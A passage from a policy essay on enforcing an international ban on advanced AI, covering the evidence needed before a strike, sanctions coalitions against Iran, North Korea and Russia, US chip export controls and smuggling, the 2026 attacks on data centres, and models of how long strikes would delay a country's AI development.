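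(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

An agency that is right nine times out of ten would be wrong about two-thirds of the sites it flagged, because compliant sites are so much more common than violations. If only 1 per cent of sites were violations, about 8 per cent of the flagged ones would be violations.

More evidence helps if it is independent. If a second, equally accurate method, such as a separate informant, agrees with the first, the probability rises from 32 to 81 per cent, and a third raises it to about 97. But when several agencies repeat one informant's story, as they did with Curveball's, it still counts as only one piece of evidence.

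A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of guilt than it looks. If 90 per cent of guilty governments and 30 per cent of innocent ones would refuse a visit, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 32 to 59 per cent. Challenge inspections are most useful when refusing has such serious consequences that innocent governments almost never do it.

How sure should a government be before it bombs? The punisher's rule has so far assumed that the target is guilty. Let p be the probability that it is, and F the extra cost of attacking an innocent country, including the dead and the loss of trust in later accusations. The punisher then strikes if

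p·d·V > c + e·W + (1 − p)·F

The table uses the earlier illustrative values of d = 0.3, c = 5 and W = 400.

| Expected harm V | Chance of major war e | Certainty needed if F = 0 | Certainty needed if F = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 30% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 57% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.10 | Never strikes | Never strikes |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 15% | 23% |

In the top row, a government that did not care about hitting innocent countries would bomb a site after a single alarm, even though the site was twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. If the government counted the harm of such mistakes, it would need to be twice as certain, so it would want a second source or an inspection. The four months in the opening scene would leave time for both.

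A government that fears extinction falls in the lower rows, where even a 32 per cent chance of guilt is enough. Its reasoning would be consistent, but allies who put V at 100 would require at least twice that probability, judging from the same evidence. The draft treaties require only "credible evidence", which each government could sincerely interpret differently. If a strike hit what turned out to be a real weather service, the sceptical allies would probably believe the next accusation even less than British MPs believed the one about Syria.

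## Keeping a sanctions coalition together

Sanctions require most of the countries that sell what the defector needs to take part, often for years, whereas a strike requires only one government with suitable aircraft and the will to use them. Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors by itself, but it could not have stopped either project by refusing to trade, because it sold nothing to Iraq or Syria. A strike may never happen because every government waits for another to carry it out, while sanctions can start on time and still fail because a few governments keep trading.

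### Waiting for another state to strike

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled the first problem as a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. As *Let George Do It* describes it, all the players decide at the same moment whether to provide something that benefits the whole group, and one volunteer is enough. In the version that matters here, each player would rather provide the benefit than go without it, but would prefer that somebody else provide it.

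Suppose that n states would each gain b from a strike, and that a state which carries one out pays c, which here includes the risk of war. A state that strikes gets b − c. A state that waits gets b unless all the others wait too. If each state waits with probability q, waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)). In an equilibrium where all the states behave alike, striking and waiting must be worth the same, so q^(n−1) equals c/b. The chance that all n states wait is then

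(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Number of states | Chance that a given state strikes, c/b = 0.25 | Chance that nobody strikes, c/b = 0.25 | Chance that nobody strikes, c/b = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 70% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 73% |

The last column fits the earlier example, in which a strike averts harm of 60 at a cost of 45. A single government in that position would strike, but ten would probably all hold back, because each would rely heavily on the other nine to strike.

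The model assumes that the states have identical stakes and cannot consult each other or share the cost. People also do not follow its equilibrium closely. In Kopányi-Peuker's *Yes, I'll do it* (2018), participants played the game once in groups of 3 to about 100. Their willingness to pay did not fall steadily as the groups grew, and a higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. The formula is therefore better evidence that governments would be tempted to wait than of how often they would do so.

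Unequal stakes can stop countries from waiting for each other to act. Suppose a strike does 25 units of harm to the country that carries it out, and brings 100 units of benefit to one country but only 20 to each of nine others. None of the nine will strike, since each would lose 5 units overall by doing so. The tenth knows this, so it strikes. Israel was in roughly that position in 2007, after President Bush chose diplomacy over bombing Syria's nuclear reactor.

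An AI ban may lack such an obvious volunteer. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than Belgium, but if the ban's supporters are right, an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. But few states could carry out a distant attack, and judging by the model, having few candidates is an advantage. These states could also agree beforehand who would act and how the others would pay, if they trusted each other enough to discuss it.

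### Profiting from other countries' restraint

An embargo can fail if a single seller breaks it. If ten countries sell a vital product and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to an embargo, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 per cent. The temptation to break the embargo also grows as sellers drop out, because the price rises and whoever is still selling makes more money.

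Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* distinguishes countries that undermine sanctions by trading with the target, which makes them money, from those that do so by giving it aid, which costs them money. The second kind is rarer because a government needs a strong political motive to pay for aid, as the Soviet Union had when it supported Cuba against the American embargo.

Trade of the first kind flourished in 2012, after the European Union had cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments. Iran sold natural gas to Turkey for Turkish lira and bought gold with the lira. To get the gold home, couriers began flying it to Dubai in hand luggage, which was legal up to 50 kilograms a visit. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. American legislation later curbed the scheme.

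Turkey belongs to NATO, and the Emirates had been an American military ally since 1994. Early found this was typical. In 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, America's allies were far more likely than other countries to become major trading partners of the target, partly because Washington was reluctant to punish them. Even one such partner greatly reduced the sanctions' chance of success. Failure may itself explain some of that association, since sanctions that are already failing last longer and give traders more time to organise.

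Lisa Martin explained in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) how a leading state can keep its partners in a sanctions coalition. By Early's summary, she thinks powerful states must coerce much of the cooperation they need. International institutions help because their members bargain over many subjects at once, so a country that abandons sanctions may lose out on other issues. Her best-known example is the European Community, which banned imports from Argentina two weeks after it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Britain was then quarrelling with the other members about farm prices and its budget payments, which gave both sides something to trade. Italy and Ireland dropped the ban after a month, but the rest kept it until the war ended.

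### Iran's oil buyers

The oil sanctions of 2012 were the most successful attempt to coerce Iran economically. An American law passed at the end of 2011 threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, but exempted banks from countries that were significantly reducing their purchases of Iranian oil. Washington reviewed these exemptions every 180 days, so each buyer had to keep cutting. The European Union banned Iranian oil from July 2012 and forbade European firms to insure tankers carrying it. Those firms insured most of the world's tankers, so some Asian buyers had to stop importing for a time. The US Energy Information Administration judged the insurance ban particularly effective.

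The figures below for Iran's oil exports also come from the EIA.

| Period | Million barrels a day | Sanctions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5 | Before the main oil measures |
| 2012 | 1.5 | American and European measures begin |
| January–September 2013 | 1.1 | Both in force |
| June 2018 | 2.7 | The United States has left the nuclear agreement and announced new sanctions |
| September 2018 | 1.9 | American oil sanctions due in November |

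Iran's oil export revenue fell from $95 billion in 2011 to $69 billion in 2012, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (2013). Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions* reports that Iran's sales to Europe fell by 78 per cent in 2012, compared with 40 per cent for its sales to Japan. Buyers could comply because other producers had oil to sell them, and EIA analysts noted that Iran's main customers had replaced its oil.

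In 2013 Iranians elected a president who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and two years later Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Sanctions probably did much to bring this about, but the Americans also dropped their long-standing demand that Iran stop enriching uranium.

The sanctions that followed President Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal tested whether Washington could pressure Iran without its partners' support. European governments opposed the sanctions, forbade European companies to comply, and set up a payment channel for trade with Iran that completed only one known transaction. Companies complied with the sanctions anyway because they feared losing access to American customers and banks. EIA data show that France and South Korea stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2018, four months before the oil sanctions took effect. By 2020 Iran was producing less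 than 2 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *Iran's crude oil production fell to an almost 40-year low in 2020* (2021), although the pandemic accounted for some of the fall.

This time the economic damage did not produce an agreement. Iran enriched more uranium, and its oil exports recovered as small Chinese refineries, which had little American business to lose, bought the oil at a discount. A government that has complied and then lost its reward has little reason to comply again. Nicholas Miller (2019), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, recommended that Washington provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a country agrees to a deal.

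The 2015 agreement also had an unusual rule for restoring UN sanctions. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. This restored the legal ban but not the coalition, because Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to enforce the sanctions. China was by then buying about nine-tenths of Iran's exported oil.

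### North Korea's change of customers

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. For ten years they covered mainly weapons, luxury goods and particular companies. China, which accounted for about 90 per cent of North Korea's trade, enforced them loosely. In 2016 and 2017, after more tests, China agreed to much harsher measures. The Council banned North Korean coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited sales of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China's imports from North Korea fell by 88 per cent in 2018.

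These sanctions hurt North Korea, and when Kim Jong-un met Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he asked for relief from most of the measures adopted since 2016. He offered to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in return, but Trump wanted more, and the talks failed. North Korea kept its weapons and found other income. Ships evaded the sanctions by transferring coal and oil to each other at sea, and UN experts investigated thefts of about $3 billion by North Korean hackers between 2017 and 2023.

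A UN panel of experts had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in the Security Council, where thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia was buying North Korean artillery shells for its war in Ukraine, so the panel would have been investigating a permanent member of the Council. The sanctions stayed in force, but the UN lost the body that documented violations. That October, eleven countries led by the United States, South Korea and Japan formed their own monitoring team without the Council's authority.

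A single veto could end the monitoring of North Korea because the panel needed renewal every year, but no single vote could stop the return of sanctions on Iran. An AI treaty would better survive one large member changing its position if inspections and sanctions continued until members voted to end them, though it could not make that member stop trading with the sanctioned country.

### Russia's imported chips

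Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan announced controls on chip sales to Russia. The American rule also covered chips that other countries made with American technology. Together these governments controlled nearly all production of advanced chips, so the coalition of suppliers was about as complete as it could be.

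Russia's chip imports nevertheless rose in value, from about $1.8 billion in 2021 to $2.5 billion in 2022. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates bought Western chips and resold them to Russia. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of a wider group of goods useful in weapons were only about 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level in the first ten months of 2023.

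Those values partly reflect higher prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2023, compared with 9 per cent for other customers. If Russia paid that increase on everything in the Kyiv researchers' count, it was getting roughly half the quantity of goods it had before. The coalition had made the goods much more expensive for Russia without cutting off the supply.

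Threatening banks worked better than pursuing traders. In December 2023 the United States warned that foreign banks could lose access to the American financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military industry. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and in March 2024 Chinese exports to Russia fell for the first time since 2022. Russian buyers then turned to smaller banks and intermediaries, and in 2025 Ukrainian investigators were still finding Western chips in Russian missiles and drones.

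European unity held better than many expected. EU sanctions need every member's consent and must be renewed regularly, which gave Hungary repeated chances to block them. In 2022 it won an exemption for pipeline oil, and despite its threats, it kept agreeing to renewals through 2025. This fits Martin's account of institutions, in which a reluctant member bargains for a concession and stays in.

### How often sanctions succeed

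Early puts the success rate of economic sanctions at between 23 and 34 per cent, depending on the database, but notes that the political scientist Robert Pape puts it in single digits. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues listed 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and classed 40 as successes, counting partial results to which sanctions contributed. Pape re-examined the 40 in 1997 and accepted five, which reduced the success rate from 35 per cent to 4. He thought that force had decided 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that the evidence on three was unclear.

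Pape's standard suits the question of whether sanctions can replace force, but the looser one is better suited to an AI ban whose members would be content to slow a project while they tried other measures. A government can't use either to judge how well the threat of sanctions works, because the list, like the record of attacks, leaves out countries that gave up in advance.

Miller investigated those missing cases in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). Since the late 1970s, American law has made the threat of sanctions against nuclear proliferators more credible. Countries that depend on the United States for trade and protection have had the most to lose, and Miller finds they have been less likely to start weapons programmes. The countries that still start programmes are mostly isolated, so sanctions seldom work on them. Suppose that 100 governments want a bomb, that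 the threat deters 80, and that sanctions stop two of the other 20. A list of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 10 per cent, even though the policy had stopped 82 of the 100 governments.

Miller's evidence includes a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries relied on American military protection, so they feared losing that as well as trade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, may also explain some of the decline in new programmes. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if a dependent government had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Members of an AI ban would therefore do well to state the penalties before anyone starts building a prohibited system.

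American nonproliferation laws are a rare case of a government committing itself in advance to impose sanctions. If a country without nuclear weapons acquires one, the Glenn Amendment cuts off much American aid and trade, and Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that the president cannot simply decline to apply these laws. President Clinton imposed the sanctions after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. But Congress can also loosen the requirements. American farmers wanted to sell wheat to Pakistan, and within seven weeks of Pakistan's first test Congress had exempted farm exports. President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

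### The narrow supply chain for AI chips

AI chips are far easier to control than the parts in a Russian missile. A missile needs a few dozen cheap chips of kinds that factories make by the million, whereas a large training run needs thousands of identical, expensive ones. Few companies can supply these, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need.

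China is trying to reproduce every step, but its progress is slow. The MIRI team argues that if China joined the United States and its allies in a ban, no country outside the ban could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips those countries already had would wear out and become obsolete. By Miller's reasoning, this dependence should make the threat of sanctions effective against nearly every country except China and the United States.

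The weak point of a chip embargo is timing, because it stops a defector from buying more chips but doesn't take away the ones it already has. In the opening scene, the country will finish training in four months. If 10 per cent of its chips failed each year, it would lose about 3 per cent of them in that time. Sanctions on chips therefore have to start while a country is still buying them, long before anyone can prove how it intends to use them.

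### American controls since 2022

The United States has been trying something similar against China, but its aim is to stay ahead in AI, whereas a ban would be meant to stop every country from building the prohibited systems. The US record still shows how consistently the most important supplier can maintain an embargo.

| Date | American decision | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
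| October 2023 | Controls on more equipment, extended to 21 more countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, extending trade blacklists to firms' subsidiaries | Tighter |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
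| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Reminder that Chinese-owned firms abroad need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 changes. They extended the restrictions to 21 more countries, all under American arms embargoes, which made it harder to route equipment through those countries.

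Trade and industry account for much of the loosening. Chip companies and friendly governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the administration dropped it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes a bargain in which the administration suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

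In January 2026 the US government stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell H200-class chips to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and enough supply for American customers. Trump had said the government would take a quarter of the proceeds, which gave the enforcer of the export controls a financial interest in the sales.

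An embargo also costs the country that imposes it. Early cites estimates that sanctions cost American businesses $12 billion to $18 billion a year in lost exports during the 1990s. The companies that lose sales know what they are losing and lobby against the sanctions, while the benefit of a safer world is spread across everyone. A treaty might help a president resist this lobbying, but the reversals came under a government that already considered Chinese AI a threat.

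### Smuggled and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with the export controls, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Senators questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

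Her question applies to any embargo that relies on companies to enforce it. *Sanctions Enforcement*, a set of lecture notes, summarises a theory that sanctions work worst when trade with the target is very small, because the target has little to lose, or very large, because companies have too much to lose by complying. The second case may apply to Nvidia, whose potential business in China is very large.

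Epoch AI estimates that at least 290,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale may leave American companies' lead intact if they have many times more chips. Under a ban, however, the absolute number matters, because fewer than a tenth of those chips would be enough for the hidden training run that Parshall described, which would be a thousand times over the draft treaties' limit.

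Some Chinese companies did not need smugglers, because an apparent gap opened for those with subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after the United States announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule (Quartz, 2026). The US government replied that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had never lapsed. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but officials did not say so explicitly until 31 May 2026.

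Others rented chips in foreign data centres. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting their exports to the United States.

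The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Running at half speed, those chips would reach the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month. A rule meant to slow Chinese competitors can exempt projects of that size, but an AI ban would have to cover them, so its threshold would need to be low enough to include many ordinary cloud customers.

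Officials may also have disagreed about the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues American export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS 2026). The announcement reads like an effort to disown the rule. If it was, foreign suppliers might reasonably wonder how strictly BIS will enforce it.

### Allies who will not be dictated to

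In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would use the kind of coercion Martin described. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

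The Netherlands already restricts these sales. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch government limited exports of some older models in 2023. The bill would cover more of those models and stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. The servicing ban would be powerful because, unlike a ban on new sales, it would affect factories that are already running.

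Dutch ministers object above all to Washington making the decision for them. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Money also matters, because ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from nearly a third the year before. Its finance chief argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own equipment faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right.

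Two Chinese state outlets have covered the quarrel. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise". *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Netherlands would consider countermeasures with the European Union if the bill passed. In early December the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill.

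This dispute is about American advantage over China, and Dutch voters have less reason to pay for that than for their own survival. The Dutch government could more easily defend a ban that also bound American companies. But it would have to be convinced of the danger, and would still want a say in the decisions. The MIRI team's draft would initially leave those decisions to the United States and China, although a ban would depend on Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips.

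### Who could sanction the United States

The United States would veto any UN sanctions against itself. Other countries could impose sanctions without the Security Council, but they could not easily copy the method that worked for the United States against Iran's customers. Banks in Asia and Europe obeyed Washington because they could not do without dollars, and no other currency gives its issuer comparable power.

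The nearest precedent is the oil embargo that Arab producers imposed in October 1973 to punish the United States for resupplying Israel in a war with Egypt and Syria. Oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the United States, which therefore bore only part of a worldwide shortage. The United States went on arming Israel, but its diplomats worked hard to arrange Israeli withdrawals, partly to get the embargo lifted. The Arab producers ended the embargo in March 1974.

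China has more leverage now. It processes most of the world's rare earths, and its threat to restrict them led the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule. But that was a modest concession. An American government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would accept much greater losses before giving up the project, and it could draw on stockpiles in the meantime.

The suppliers of AI chips could do more direct damage. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together stopped supplying American companies, Nvidia could not replace most of what it sells. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML contain light sources made in California. Each government would risk its own security or its largest company over a danger that the Americans denied. Even if all three took that risk, American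 developers would keep the chips they already had, which outnumber those in any other country.

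## Attacks on data centres and the time they would buy

Sanctions leave a defector with the chips it already has, so a punisher has to destroy those chips to take them away. Before 2026, nobody had much experience of attacking large commercial data centres. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since attacked some. All three were already at war, and none was enforcing a ban on AI, so their attacks are weak evidence of whether a government would use force to enforce one. They are better evidence of how much damage such buildings survive, how quickly their owners recover and who else suffers.

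### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. RUSI calls this the first use of physical force against the public cloud, meaning computers that anyone can rent over the internet. Banks, payment services and other businesses in the region lost service.

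AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from its fire-suppression systems. In September the company said it could not recover data held only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If falling debris caused the damage there, Iran may have come up with this justification afterwards. RUSI also thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. It suggests other motives, such as frightening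 foreign investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life.

Under the laws of war, an armed force may attack a building that serves both civilians and an enemy's military only if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients and can move a client's work from one country to another with little interruption, so an attacker can rarely know what it would destroy.

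About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute. By then the UN Security Council had condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states. But in October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

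### Yandex and Sberbank

In late September 2026, Russian strikes damaged at least six data centres in Ukraine, and one strike cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia claimed the data centres were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. Within four nights in October, Ukraine hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

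Two of the Yandex sites shut down completely, and the third lost part of its equipment. Together they had a capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 in Memphis was drawing that summer. The disruption spread far beyond the sites. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that some people could not reach their money, diabetics had problems with glucose monitoring services, and customers in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food.

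On 14 October, Ukrainian drones attacked a data centre that the state bank Sberbank was building in the Saratov region. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026) reports that the bank's first deputy chief executive confirmed the attack. The regional governor said the attack on the surrounding city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

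The Sberbank building was unfinished and had no customers to cut off, so this strike looks more like an attempt to limit what Russia could do later. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the whole series of strikes as apparently aimed at Russian AI. But Ukraine said it was retaliating, and Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places the Yandex strikes in a wider campaign against the Russian economy. The Sberbank strike only loosely resembles a preventive attack on an AI data centre, though no other strike so far has come closer.

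Ukraine hit the sites where Yandex kept all three of the supercomputers it uses to train AI models, which are Russia's best-known AI machines, but it is unclear whether the strikes damaged them. In mid-October, four specialists thought that fire and smoke had probably done the supercomputers serious harm and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Eleven days later, Yandex said that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already moved them, as Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports. Yandex had good reason to reassure its customers, but if it was telling the truth, Ukraine hit the buildings without destroying any of the supercomputers.

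Ordinary services took longer to recover. An industry source expected replacement equipment to take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the rest, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). By early December it had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files on Yandex Disk, its file-storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

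### Whether data centres have become normal targets

One objection to MAIM was that governments would treat a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. After Iran attacked data centres in March, RUSI expected other countries to do the same. Within seven months Russia and Ukraine had both hit data centres, so a government that bombed one now would not be setting a precedent.

But all three attackers gave familiar wartime reasons, saying that the enemy's forces were using the buildings or that the enemy had attacked data centres first. None claimed that developing AI was itself a reason to attack, as a punisher would have to. A punisher would also probably be attacking a country at peace, and much of the outrage would be about that. The Emirates had not attacked Iran, and the Security Council's condemnation suggests that other governments cared more about which countries Iran attacked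 than which buildings it hit.

The attacks could make enforcement more dangerous. European, British and American regulations already treat data centres as critical or essential infrastructure, and RUSI expects pressure on other governments to do the same. A government that has told its public these buildings are vital will find it harder to ignore the loss of one. In the punisher's rule, the precedents of 2026 may therefore have raised e, the chance that a strike leads to a major war. They may also have slightly lowered c, the direct cost of a strike, if c includes diplomatic damage.

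Superintelligence Strategy, the paper that introduced MAIM, proposed building AI data centres far from cities. Distance would not have protected Yandex's users, because the company ran payments and other everyday services from the same sites as its AI. To limit the harm from an attack, governments would have to keep AI training and everyday services in separate buildings. But a country that builds prohibited AI has an incentive to keep them together, because an attacker will struggle to meet the draft treaties' requirement to limit harm to civilians if the system is trained in the same halls that hold hospital records.

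Iran also showed that a country with a weak AI industry can damage the AI industry of a stronger country. The Modern War Institute notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. American companies' sites in the Gulf lack that protection, and in 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If these are built, a defector in the region will have more targets to retaliate against.

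### How long strikes would delay a great power

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how far destroying computing power would set back the United States or China. It starts from the effective computing power needed to reach a milestone such as superintelligence. Effective computing power is the chips' raw output multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a country can reach the milestone with more chips, better software or both.

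The model uses a published forecast of growth in the world's computing power. China's share of the total falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the strike, because the author expects tighter controls on the chips China can buy, smuggle or rent. In the model, software improves faster when developers have more computing power for experiments, a relationship taken from the AI Futures Project. The author then removes some of the chips, runs the forecast again and measures the delay.

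A single attack on existing data centres causes little delay, even if it destroys 90 per cent of a country's computing power, because new chips soon replace the lost ones. The longest delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times the longest delay from attacking data centres. Attacking both adds little to the maximum delay but remains useful until later in the race. Destroying 90 per cent of new computing power every month works much better than any single attack, but it would mean a long bombing campaign.

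The author estimates that attacks would cause an overall delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. An attacker would probably have to destroy several dozen sites, some with more than one building.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and would double its total every year, reaching 400 after two years. One attack destroys 90 per cent of its existing chips, and another cuts the supply of new ones by 90 per cent. Suppose also that the leading developer would normally have a tenth of the country's computing power. The last column shows how much it would have if the government gave it nine-tenths of the chips that survived or arrived later.

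| Attack | Country's total after two years | Leading developer's normal tenth | Leading developer after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | – |
| Existing chips | 310 | 31 | 279 |
| Chip production | 130 | 13 | 117 |
| Both | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Both, then 90% of new chips as they arrive | 13 | 1.3 | 12 |

The country loses more from the attack on production because most of the chips it would have had after two years had not been made at the start. Pooling makes up for nearly all of the leading developer's loss in the combined attack. If the attacker hits only production, pooling leaves that developer with almost three times the computing power it would have had in peacetime. The 2026 model gives similar results when the leading company gets nine-tenths of the surviving chips and uses them all for research. Its author warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could speed up the leading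 American laboratory in this way.

Pooling would help less in a country where one company already owned most of the chips. A developer with 45 per cent of them could only about double its share. In one of the model's scenarios, the government pools the chips in the same month as the attack, which seems fast, given that they belong to rival companies and run other customers' work.

### What the estimate depends on

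The growth of computing power matters most for attacks on existing chips. Let f be the share of a country's chips that an attack destroys, and g the factor by which its total would otherwise grow each year. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country has gᵗ − f after t years, counting its original total as 1. It is back where it started when that equals 1, which takes

ln(1 + f) / ln g years

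| Growth without an attack | Recovery after losing 50% | Recovery after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 4 months | 7 months |
| Doubles each year | 7 months | 11 months |
| Grows by 25% a year | 22 months | 35 months |

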